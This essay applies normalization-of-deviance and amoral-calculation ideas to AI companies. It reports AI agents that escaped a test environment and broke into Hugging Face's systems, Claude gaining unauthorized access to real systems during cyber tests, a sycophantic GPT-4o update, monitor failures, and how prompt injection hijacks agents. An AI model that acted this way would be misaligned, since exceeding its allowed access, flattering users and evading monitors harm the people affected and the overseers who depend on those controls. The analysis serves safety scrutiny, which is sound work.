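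Ford's Pinto memo may also have been a mixed case. If Ford's managers regarded the memo's comparison as ordinary business, they could have foreseen the deaths without considering their way of deciding deviant. Normal business practice would then explain why they felt no guilt, but not show that they were unaware of the harm.

When employees approve a release by checking it against a set limit, it matters who wrote the procedure and who could have reconsidered it. Executives may sincerely believe the limit is safe, or they may have chosen it because it lets the company release almost anything and spares employees an uncomfortable decision. Employees would apply it the same way in either case. An investigator who interviewed only those employees could therefore find no amoral calculators, even if the people who set the limit had expected serious harm and cared only about revenue.

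## AI cases that resemble normalization

Emilio Barkett and three colleagues believe they are the first to apply Vaughan's idea at length to the companies that build the most capable AI models. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published in September 2026, they name four mechanisms and look for each in those companies.

Production pressure comes from competition among a few companies and from rivalry between the United States and China. It makes safety tests look like obstacles, and eventually the people who urge caution have to prove their case. False assurance comes from good scores on standard tests and from earlier models that caused no catastrophe. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives have different incentives and see different information, so testers can document a danger without having the authority to act on it. Independent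 oversight is weak because the companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

Vaughan's explanation had three parts: the belief the booster engineers built up through their own decisions, the culture of production, and structural secrecy. Barkett and colleagues keep structural secrecy but reduce the culture of production to competitive pressure, leaving out the demands for technical rigour and following procedure. They also treat weak oversight as a separate mechanism, whereas Vaughan saw the safety reviewers' dependence on NASA as part of structural secrecy.

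Their biggest change is to replace the engineers' reasoning with false assurance. NASA never cleared a shuttle flight just because the previous one had landed safely. After the worst damage, its engineers ran tests, identified a cause and calculated a safety margin. An AI company that relaxes simply because nothing has gone wrong is making a cruder mistake than NASA did. Evidence of Vaughan's process in an AI company would be a series of careful documents in which staff explain why each new flaw is tolerable.

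Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such evidence. Safety researchers have resigned, companies have rewritten their safety policies, and models with good test scores have behaved badly in use. All of this is consistent with normalization, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. Some of the resignations fit amoral calculation at least as well, since a researcher who leaves because the company puts products before safety is accusing it of making a choice.

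One proposed partial test is to compare the dates of policy revisions with outside events. Revisions that follow new safety information suggest that companies are learning, while revisions that follow competitors' moves and become more permissive over time suggest drift. For example, a company might cut the outside testing it requires before a release from two weeks to one. The change would look like learning if it followed a study showing that testing in the second week never found anything, and like drift if it followed a rival's launch.

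Researchers could carry out this test with public documents, but it can't distinguish normalization from calculation, because an amoral calculator would also loosen a policy when a rival launched. The timing of a revision can also mislead. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists revised thresholds for two dangers: models that automate AI research, and models that help people develop new biological or chemical weapons. Companies are likely to revise a threshold as their models approach it, because that is when they learn most about it, but that is also when keeping it could first put them at a disadvantage.

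### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, is documented well enough to examine in detail. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. OpenAI explained a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

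In one stage of training, a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on standard sets of questions and gave it to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it informally calls "vibe checks." Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's launch process included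 no test for sycophancy.

The company considered holding back the update based only on the testers' impressions, but launched it because the users who had tried it responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

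Thiokol's managers showed a similar preference for numbers the night before the *Challenger* launch, when they relied on a calculated margin and Boisjoly could not quantify his concern about the cold. In both cases, the numbers did not measure what people were worried about.

Another weakness of OpenAI's trial with users was that sycophancy could improve the results, because people often enjoy being agreed with. A trial that measures whether users like a model is therefore poorly suited to finding harms that come from pleasing them.

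The comparison is limited, however, because Boisjoly named the part that might fail, explained how, and recommended against launching. OpenAI does not report that any tester recommended withholding the update, and it is more reasonable to overrule a vague discomfort than a specific warning. It is also debatable whether sycophancy was a known flaw. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But that research was not yet part of the launch process, and the testers who sensed something wrong had not connected it with sycophancy. Different people each knew part of the problem, much as happens under structural secrecy.

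A more serious difference is that normalization requires repetition. The update would be a good example if OpenAI had seen sycophancy in one version after another and accepted a little more each time. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but its post-mortem doesn't describe testers' warnings before any of the others. A single decision like this is better described as an error of judgement, or perhaps as a first acceptance like NASA's in 1981. OpenAI also reversed the update within days.

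The same post-mortem contains a better candidate for normalization. OpenAI explained that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. It also tested for false answers and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch. If a company measures a flaw in each model but its procedure rarely lets that flaw stop a release, it has something like NASA's category of acceptable risk. The procedure may still have been sensible, because every model gives some false answers and a strict limit could have prevented any release. After the update, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over such problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good.

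OpenAI's account mostly does not fit calculation on the five questions that distinguish it from normalization. The company apparently did not foresee serious harm, since it expected a fairly subtle change and did not announce the update in advance. It thought the model had passed its review, although its own published guidelines discouraged sycophancy. It consciously weighed favourable results against the testers' unease but does not mention weighing revenue against harm to users. The account does not show that a limit had moved or that anyone kept a warning from the decision-makers.

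But OpenAI wrote this account after the decision had gone wrong, when an honest mistake was the least damaging explanation. It also omits how many testers were uneasy and how strongly they expressed it. Messages written before the launch would be much better evidence, and the lawsuits over GPT-4o may make some public.

### AI agents and hidden instructions

Developers knew far more about another flaw, prompt injection, which affects AI agents. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading email, browsing the web or running code, without a person directing each step. If someone hides an instruction in a web page, an agent that reads the page may follow it. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the page, and the agent might send the user's private files to a stranger. This can happen because the model receives both the user's request and the page as text and cannot reliably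 tell which to obey.

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the AI industry had normalized this danger. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the core of Rehberger's essay. Rehberger starts from the premise that models will not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies let them take actions with serious consequences. Most of the time this goes well, so vendors and the organizations that use their products become less careful or stop having a person check what the agent does. He writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

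He is right that the inference is bad, and it is weaker than NASA's inference from safe landings. Ignition put every O-ring under pressure, so each flight tested the seals to some extent. An agent that has read 10,000 harmless emails has not been tested against an attack. Even if 20 of those emails had contained attacks and all 20 had failed, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as 14%, by the same arithmetic used for the shuttle's safe flights. Attackers can also study their failures and try something else.

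It is harder to tell whether anyone has come to believe that agents are safe. Rehberger infers this belief from how companies behave, but a vendor could behave the same way while fully aware of the danger. It might have judged the sales worth the risk, or warned its customers and left the decision to them.

Normalization may be easier to find among customers. An employee might approve each of an agent's actions by hand for three months, see nothing go wrong, and then switch on automatic approval, sincerely believing that the agent's record justifies relaxing the safeguard. The vendor may still be telling people that the product is safe because a human checks every action.

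If Rehberger's description is accurate, what people accept has been shifting, as it would under normalization. Structural secrecy explains little here, because security researchers discuss prompt injection in public. His argument doesn't establish whether vendors expect serious harm or weigh it against their sales.

It is also unclear what standard the vendors have departed from. NASA's engineers originally designed a joint that was not supposed to erode, so anyone could later see how far they had departed from that standard. Barkett and colleagues point out that a new technology has no mature standard, and that whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. If the first agents on sale were already vulnerable, selling another vulnerable agent does not loosen the standard.

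Simon Willison, a programmer who has long worried about prompt injection, asks whether anyone will care about it before an attack causes economic harm that makes headlines. Smaller warnings are easy to miss, because a company whose agent happens to ignore a hidden instruction may never find out that the instruction was there.

### The warnings before OpenAI's 2026 testing incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products, and the company never intended to release the model mainly responsible. Although this was not a release, OpenAI's staff had faced a similar decision, because they had seen warning signs and had to choose whether to continue.

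In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent communicating with other agents without authorization, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July.

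The next day, agents found another way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know for about a week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It learned on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

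The failure to connect these signals looks like structural secrecy. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents in early July did not know about the agents' unauthorized communication or did not understand its significance, though another team had seen some of it in May. OpenAI has not explained why. The team may have thought it unimportant or reported it to the wrong people, or someone may have preferred not to interrupt the work.

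The advice to continue on 27 June is harder to explain by missing information, because the responders had already found that the agents were using a shared service in unauthorized ways. They may have seen this as ordinary for a test of how well the agents could attack software. Suspicious activity was to be expected in such a test, so an alert that would alarm people elsewhere may have seemed normal. That would be close to what Vaughan calls a routine signal. But OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons, and there is no sign that they had accepted a series of similar alerts before.

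The repairs of early July are the closest parallel with NASA. After the nozzle joint failure of April 1985, Thiokol found a cause specific to that joint and kept flying. OpenAI's staff similarly fixed the specific weaknesses that agents had used and resumed testing. Repairing a specific fault is normal, competent engineering, but in both cases people treated a sign of a wider problem as a local fault, and the repair gave them a reason to continue.

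Amoral calculation is a poor explanation for the decision to continue the test. Stopping would have delayed OpenAI somewhat. The continued test led to attacks on Hugging Face and on OpenAI itself, whose agents read 956 of its stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even a manager who cared nothing about Hugging Face would have stopped the test if they had foreseen this. OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 17 July also suggests real ignorance. However, a manager who expected only a small risk could have knowingly accepted it to keep the work on schedule, and nobody outside the company has seen a risk estimate that would show whether this happened.

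The outside evidence is weakest for the period that matters most, May and June, when the warnings came. OpenAI asked METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to analyse the incident. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The public account of the earlier warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing how its staff responded to them.

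Barkett and colleagues cite the incident as proof that their concern about false assurance is no longer hypothetical. It proves that capable agents can escape a test and do damage, but it does not show that earlier successes had reassured OpenAI's staff, which is the part of their argument that most needs evidence. OpenAI later paused some of its work and delayed its Astra model, so it was willing to interrupt its plans once it recognized the danger.

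### Why nothing has gone wrong

Developers with an uneventful record have to decide how much to infer from it. In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe. The company considered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and judged the risk to be low. Among other things, it claimed that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that its experience with earlier models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones.

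Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

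A simple calculation shows why the reason matters. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is

*m* × *c* × *b*

where *m* is the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, *c* is the chance that such a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and *b* is the chance that it gets past the safeguards. If *m* is 10%, *c* is 1% and *b* is 50%, the risk is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The developer will very probably see nothing go wrong. If the next model is no worse aligned and faces the same safeguards, but *c* has risen to 50%, the risk becomes 2.5%, or 1 in 40. These numbers are invented, but they show how a good record can depend almost entirely on *c* and reveal very little about *m* or *b*.

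The shuttle's record had the same weakness, since launches in milder weather gave little evidence of how the joints would behave in the cold. For an AI developer, the conditions change with each more capable model.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

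A record can also look uneventful because nobody has read it properly. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the search had missed some, including one from January that showed a fourth incident. That serious failure had passed for an ordinary test for about seven months. In each case the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet.

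According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. That is much better evidence than a lack of reports, because the company had looked for such cases. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic also learned that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. If no harm came to light in that time, its absence could not be attributed to the safeguard.

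None of this shows that Anthropic has normalized the danger, and some of the evidence suggests that it has not. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low," whereas NASA's descriptions of O-ring damage became more reassuring. Anthropic also warns in its report that a model's capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. People who have stopped seeing a danger do not usually list the ways in which they may be underestimating it. But NASA also recorded its doubt about the secondary ring in 1980, and this had little effect on later decisions.

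Answers to the five questions only partly show which explanation fits Anthropic. The company says it does not expect a catastrophe, and it appears to believe it is following its procedure for assessing the risk. Its risk rating has gone up, but the revised thresholds could have moved in either direction for good or bad reasons. Evidence of whether its managers weighed the danger against the benefits of a release would be in internal discussions, which METR's reviewers did not see because they relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report.

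The question about information is also hard to settle. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic left them out deliberately, but it showed them to outside critics, which a company trying to hide a weakness would be unlikely to do. It also had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, and did neither.

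Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers produce new evidence of safety for each more capable model, and treat earlier releases as precedent, not as proof that the new model is safe. This would make developers less likely to credit a model's good behaviour to its training when the model was merely too weak to do much harm. But producing that evidence requires measuring what the new model can do, which METR finds increasingly difficult.

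## AI cases that resemble calculation, and risk accepted in the open

An AI developer may know that its model can cause harm and release it anyway because the release is profitable. To show that this happened, an accuser needs evidence that managers foresaw the harm, compared it with the gain and counted it only as a cost to the company. Several AI developers now face such accusations, some based on unproven claims in lawsuits and others on an internal rulebook or sworn testimony.

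### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they allege that the chatbot, running on GPT-4o, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from turning to his family.

Adam's parents say OpenAI's automatic monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nobody stepped in. They also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of a Google event, and compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. In October 2025 they went further and accused the company of intentional misconduct. They cited a change in its published instructions for its models, which at first required a model to refuse to discuss suicide and later required it to stay in the conversation.

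The launch date comes closest to amoral calculation, because it suggests that OpenAI gave up safety testing to gain an advantage over a competitor. But a manager who cuts a test short may believe that the rest of it would have found nothing. To show calculation, the parents would need something like a message in which a manager estimated the danger of skipping the tests. The flags are even weaker evidence of anyone's state of mind, since a computer raised them and perhaps no employee read them. The new instructions may have kept users talking longer, which is good for business, but there is also a humane reason not to cut off a suicidal person.

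OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use, and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it. But when his parents first sued, the company had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The flaw was known while Adam was using the chatbot only if staff had learned of it before his death, rather than from his case.

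The litigation has grown since then. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count a dozen earlier complaints against OpenAI from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organization that helped bring the Raine case, and four more that it filed on 14 October 2026. A California court is handling many of these in one coordinated proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026) says one of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Other families have sued separately. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

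On the same day in October, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. They mainly charge that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They also cite whistleblowers who say that OpenAI should know its products are dangerous, and they treat the models' flattery as a way of making users dependent. These are all allegations, and proving the main charge would not necessarily prove calculation, because a company that misleads its customers about a danger may have misled itself first.

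### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The evidence from Meta is better in one respect, because the company wrote it for its own use. In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published parts of Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour, which ran to more than 200 pages. They permitted a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to Horwitz, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, and said they were errors that contradicted its policies.

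Someone imagined a chatbot flirting with a child, decided how far it could go and wrote the answer down, so this danger did not go unnoticed in a long summary. The standards also stated that the answers they allowed were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable." Thiokol's engineers had used very similar wording in 1985, when they called gas leaking past an O-ring "not desirable but is acceptable."

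The published passages nevertheless contain no comparison of gain and harm, and no reason for drawing the line where it is. Executives may have wanted chatbots that teenagers would enjoy, and accepted some harm to get them. The line may equally have come from a long series of small rulings, each a little more permissive than the last, until a sentence that would shock parents seemed ordinary to the people who wrote it. Earlier drafts would help decide between these explanations. If a strict rule about children had been loosened after someone complained that the chatbots were dull, calculation would be much more likely.

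### Grok and the photographs

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers a chatbot called Grok on the social network X. In the last days of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok produced the pictures and posted them in public. Campaigners had warned the previous August that xAI's image tools invited this kind of abuse, so it was a known flaw.

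On 9 January 2026, X limited Grok's image generation on its platform to paying subscribers. Several governments objected, and the British prime minister's office complained that X had turned making unlawful images into a premium service. About five days later, after regulators had opened investigations, X announced that Grok would no longer let any user, including subscribers, edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

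This sequence is roughly what the amoral-calculator model predicts. The company kept the feature and charged for it while the likely penalty was small, then gave it up when the penalty grew. But the first restriction may have had a safety reason, since a paying customer is easier to trace than an anonymous one. Musk also said that critics wanted an excuse for censorship. If he meant it, he resembles Kagan and Scholz's political citizen, though his sincerity would not have made the women in the photographs any better off.

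No published xAI document from those weeks compares the harm with the revenue. The timing suggests a motive, but it would have been the same if managers had not grasped the scale of the abuse until regulators forced them to look.

### Testimony about a safety review

The most relevant sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and others. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and accused them of betraying that mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, as Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati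 tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

If Murati is right, this is a different kind of evidence from a shortened test or a flagged message. Normalization works through people who think they are following the procedure, whereas someone who invents a legal opinion to avoid a review knows that the procedure applies. But the testimony does not show that he expected the model to hurt anyone. An executive may dodge a review because he is sure the product is safe and finds the review tedious. Tokenfeed's *The CEO of the AI Safety Company Allegedly Lied About AI Safety*, a commentary with a strong opinion of Altman, reports that Murati checked with the company's general counsel and sent the model to the board anyway, so the safeguard worked here.

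Murati now runs a competing company and had a long-standing quarrel with Altman, who she said had undermined her. These are reasons to treat her account with caution, although she risked a perjury charge if she lied.

Another witness, the former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell, described how Microsoft had offered a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board evaluated it. AIChief's *Musk's Lawsuit Puts OpenAI's Safety to the Test* reports her view that the model itself posed no significant risk, but that a company should get used to following its safety processes while the stakes are low. Her view is close to Vaughan's point about the first acceptance of O-ring erosion in 1981. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the episode was one of the reasons OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman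 in 2023.

The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict provides little evidence about the safety board either way, because the case concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission and the judge had warned the lawyers not to turn it into a debate about AI safety.

The New Yorker based an April 2026 investigation on memos by OpenAI's former chief scientist and notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now leads Anthropic. According to Tech Brew's summary, OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the danger that AI could disempower or destroy humanity. The team reportedly got between 1% and 2%, on the oldest hardware, and OpenAI later dissolved it. Computing power that does not go to safety research can go to products, so somebody was choosing between the two. Calculation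 would produce this pattern, but so would an organization that always puts urgent requests ahead of important ones, without anyone ever deciding to deprive the safety team of computing power.

None of these cases has yet produced a document like the Pinto memo, which weighed harm against money. This may be because managers did not think in those terms, or because lawyers have taught two generations of managers not to write such memos.

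### Releasing a model in order to learn

Both explanations assume that people hide something about the danger, either from themselves (normalization of deviance) or from anyone who might interfere (the amoral calculator). But AI developers often publish a description of the flaw, explain why they think the release is worthwhile, and go ahead.

OpenAI calls the policy behind many such releases iterative deployment. The developer releases a system, watches for problems in use and corrects them afterwards. One argument for it is that testing can miss rare problems. If a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a million, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have only about a 1% chance of seeing it even once. If 500 million people then have one conversation each in a week, it will happen about 500 times, and the developer has a good chance of hearing about it.

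Defenders of the policy add that gradual release gives everyone else, including schools, employers and legislators, time to get used to a fairly weak system before a stronger one arrives. They also argue that mistakes come early, when they do less damage. A company that kept its models secret until it thought them perfect would eventually release a far more powerful system that no outsider had examined.

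The drawback, by the same arithmetic, is that the developer learns about the flaw from 500 dangerous conversations a week. Learning this way is defensible if people notice the failures quickly, each failure does limited harm, and the developer can undo that harm. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 met the first condition, because users complained within days. When agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI took about a week to find out that they were its own, so that case failed the condition.

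In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and attacked the policy in an essay for The Atlantic. In three and a half years at the company, he had helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main objection, that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures," and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable.

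The word "guarantees" is fair if the company makes enough releases. With a 10% chance of a serious failure each time, the chance of at least one in 12 releases is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Defenders of iterative deployment would accept this and reply that each failure makes the next one less likely. Robinson's second point therefore matters more. If a failure today has a 10% chance and would do $10 million of damage, the expected loss is $1 million. If the developer learns from that failure and cuts the chance to 5%, but the next model can do ten times as much damage, the expected loss rises fivefold to $5 million.

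华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese report that retells much of the essay, describes how OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the Hugging Face incident, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm without shutting the model down, and a person stopped the training run two and a half hours later. Robinson also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He thinks AI companies should work more like those industries, with several layers of protection, so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster.

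OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage. Its spokesperson told Reuters, in *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) supports this, reporting that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced ones. An organization that had normalized its warnings would be unlikely to do that. But the pauses came after agents had escaped, so they also fit the method Robinson criticizes, in which caution follows failure.

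Robinson does not describe his former colleagues as amoral calculators. He wrote that they are smart and "try to make good choices," according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). His complaint that people were always sprinting towards the next launch sounds much more like Vaughan's culture of production. One large difference is that NASA's booster engineers had to explain each burned O-ring before they could call it acceptable, whereas a company that practises iterative deployment has announced in advance that some failures will occur as part of the work. It therefore has no need to reinterpret them afterwards.

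### Leaders who say the danger is real

Some people at AI companies openly accept a danger far greater than a flawed chatbot. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade was above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. He also judged current models to be low-risk and saw the danger in where development is heading, so he can support releasing current models without contradicting himself.

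Others put the figure higher or decline to give one. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and was later chief scientist of the British government's AI safety institute, estimated about 50%. Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, wrote that the rapid growth of AI capabilities carries a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Nobody can check such estimates against a record of past extinctions, so they are weak evidence of how large the risk is, but people who put the chance of everyone dying above 1 in 10 have not stopped seeing the danger.

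The fullest public argument for continuing AI development despite the risks comes from the head of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

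He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which makes promises easier to check but does not by itself slow progress.

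Amodei publicly weighs the risks of AI against its benefits. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that such cures would save 20 million people a year, so that a one-year delay would lead to 20 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, a delay that lowered the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point, say from 10% to 9.75%, would save the same number on average. Amodei believes that a year or two of extra time, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If he is right, even someone who cares intensely about the cures should want the delay.

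The comparison is crude because it ignores future generations, whose inclusion would strengthen the case for delay, and assumes that a delay would make AI safer. Amodei doubted this in 2023, when he thought models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. But the comparison shows that Anthropic cannot justify continuing simply by saying that the benefits outweigh the danger. The company also needs an argument about what would happen if it slowed down alone.

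### Would less careful companies take over?

Amodei argues that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers." People often argue more broadly that if a careful company dropped out, careless competitors of any nationality would take over the field. The argument holds only if competitors would carry on at much the same speed and be less careful, and if the careful company would do more good by staying in the race than harm by making it faster.

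The evidence on whether others would carry on is mixed. Several companies and at least two countries are competing, so no single company can stop AI by leaving. However, Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Amodei's rivals at the head of some of the world's largest AI companies supported a slowdown within days. Supporting a slowdown requires no sacrifice until somebody has to go first, and Amodei warns that some useful agreements between companies are legally difficult without government help. Still, the premise that others would carry on is weaker than it was when no competitor would discuss a slowdown.

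Whether the others are less careful is harder to judge, because nearly every company believes this of its rivals. OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Musk, who runs a for-profit AI company, told the court in Oakland that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to profit from it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Some of these beliefs may be true, since several companies can be more careful than the worst one. Campbell, a critic of OpenAI, conceded at the trial that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than xAI's. But these beliefs should be confirmed by outsiders, because they flatter the companies that hold them.

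The remaining premise matters most and has the least evidence. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% without the careful company. Its research and good example lower this by 3 percentage points, but its presence as another strong competitor makes everybody hurry. The company is right to stay if the hurry adds 1 point, but it makes the world more dangerous if the hurry adds 5. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei says Anthropic aims to start a "race to the top," in which companies compete on safety, but he acknowledges that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Successive companies, each founded to be safer than the last, have certainly increased the number of competitors.

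OpenAI's charter addressed this problem by promising that if another careful project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. According to notes obtained by The New Yorker, Amodei made this clause his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019, then discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had gained a veto over any such merger. The notes are Amodei's, and he later became a competitor. If they are accurate, a company can enter the race intending to leave it when that would be safest, then give up its ability to leave in exchange for funding.

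Even if all three premises hold, they are only reasons for a company to remain among the leading developers. People sometimes use them to justify more, but they do not show that a company must release a particular model with a particular flaw in a particular week. Delaying a chatbot for a month to repair its safeguards for suicidal users would not let an authoritarian government dominate the future.

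### Weighing, objecting or filling in a form

Of Kagan and Scholz's three types, the political citizen seems closest to a developer that states a danger and proceeds, because a political citizen acts on principle and defends its conduct openly. The match is only partial, since a political citizen breaks a rule that it considers unreasonable. Most AI releases break no rule, and Amodei is asking governments to impose more rules. Musk's complaint about censorship fits the type better than Anthropic's position does.

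Leaders who publish their reasons are better described as calculating but not amoral. They foresee the harm, count it as a harm to other people and argue that the alternative is worse. A reader can think the argument is mistaken, or suspect that leaders whose companies make money from AI were always likely to find it convincing, without thinking they are indifferent to the harm.

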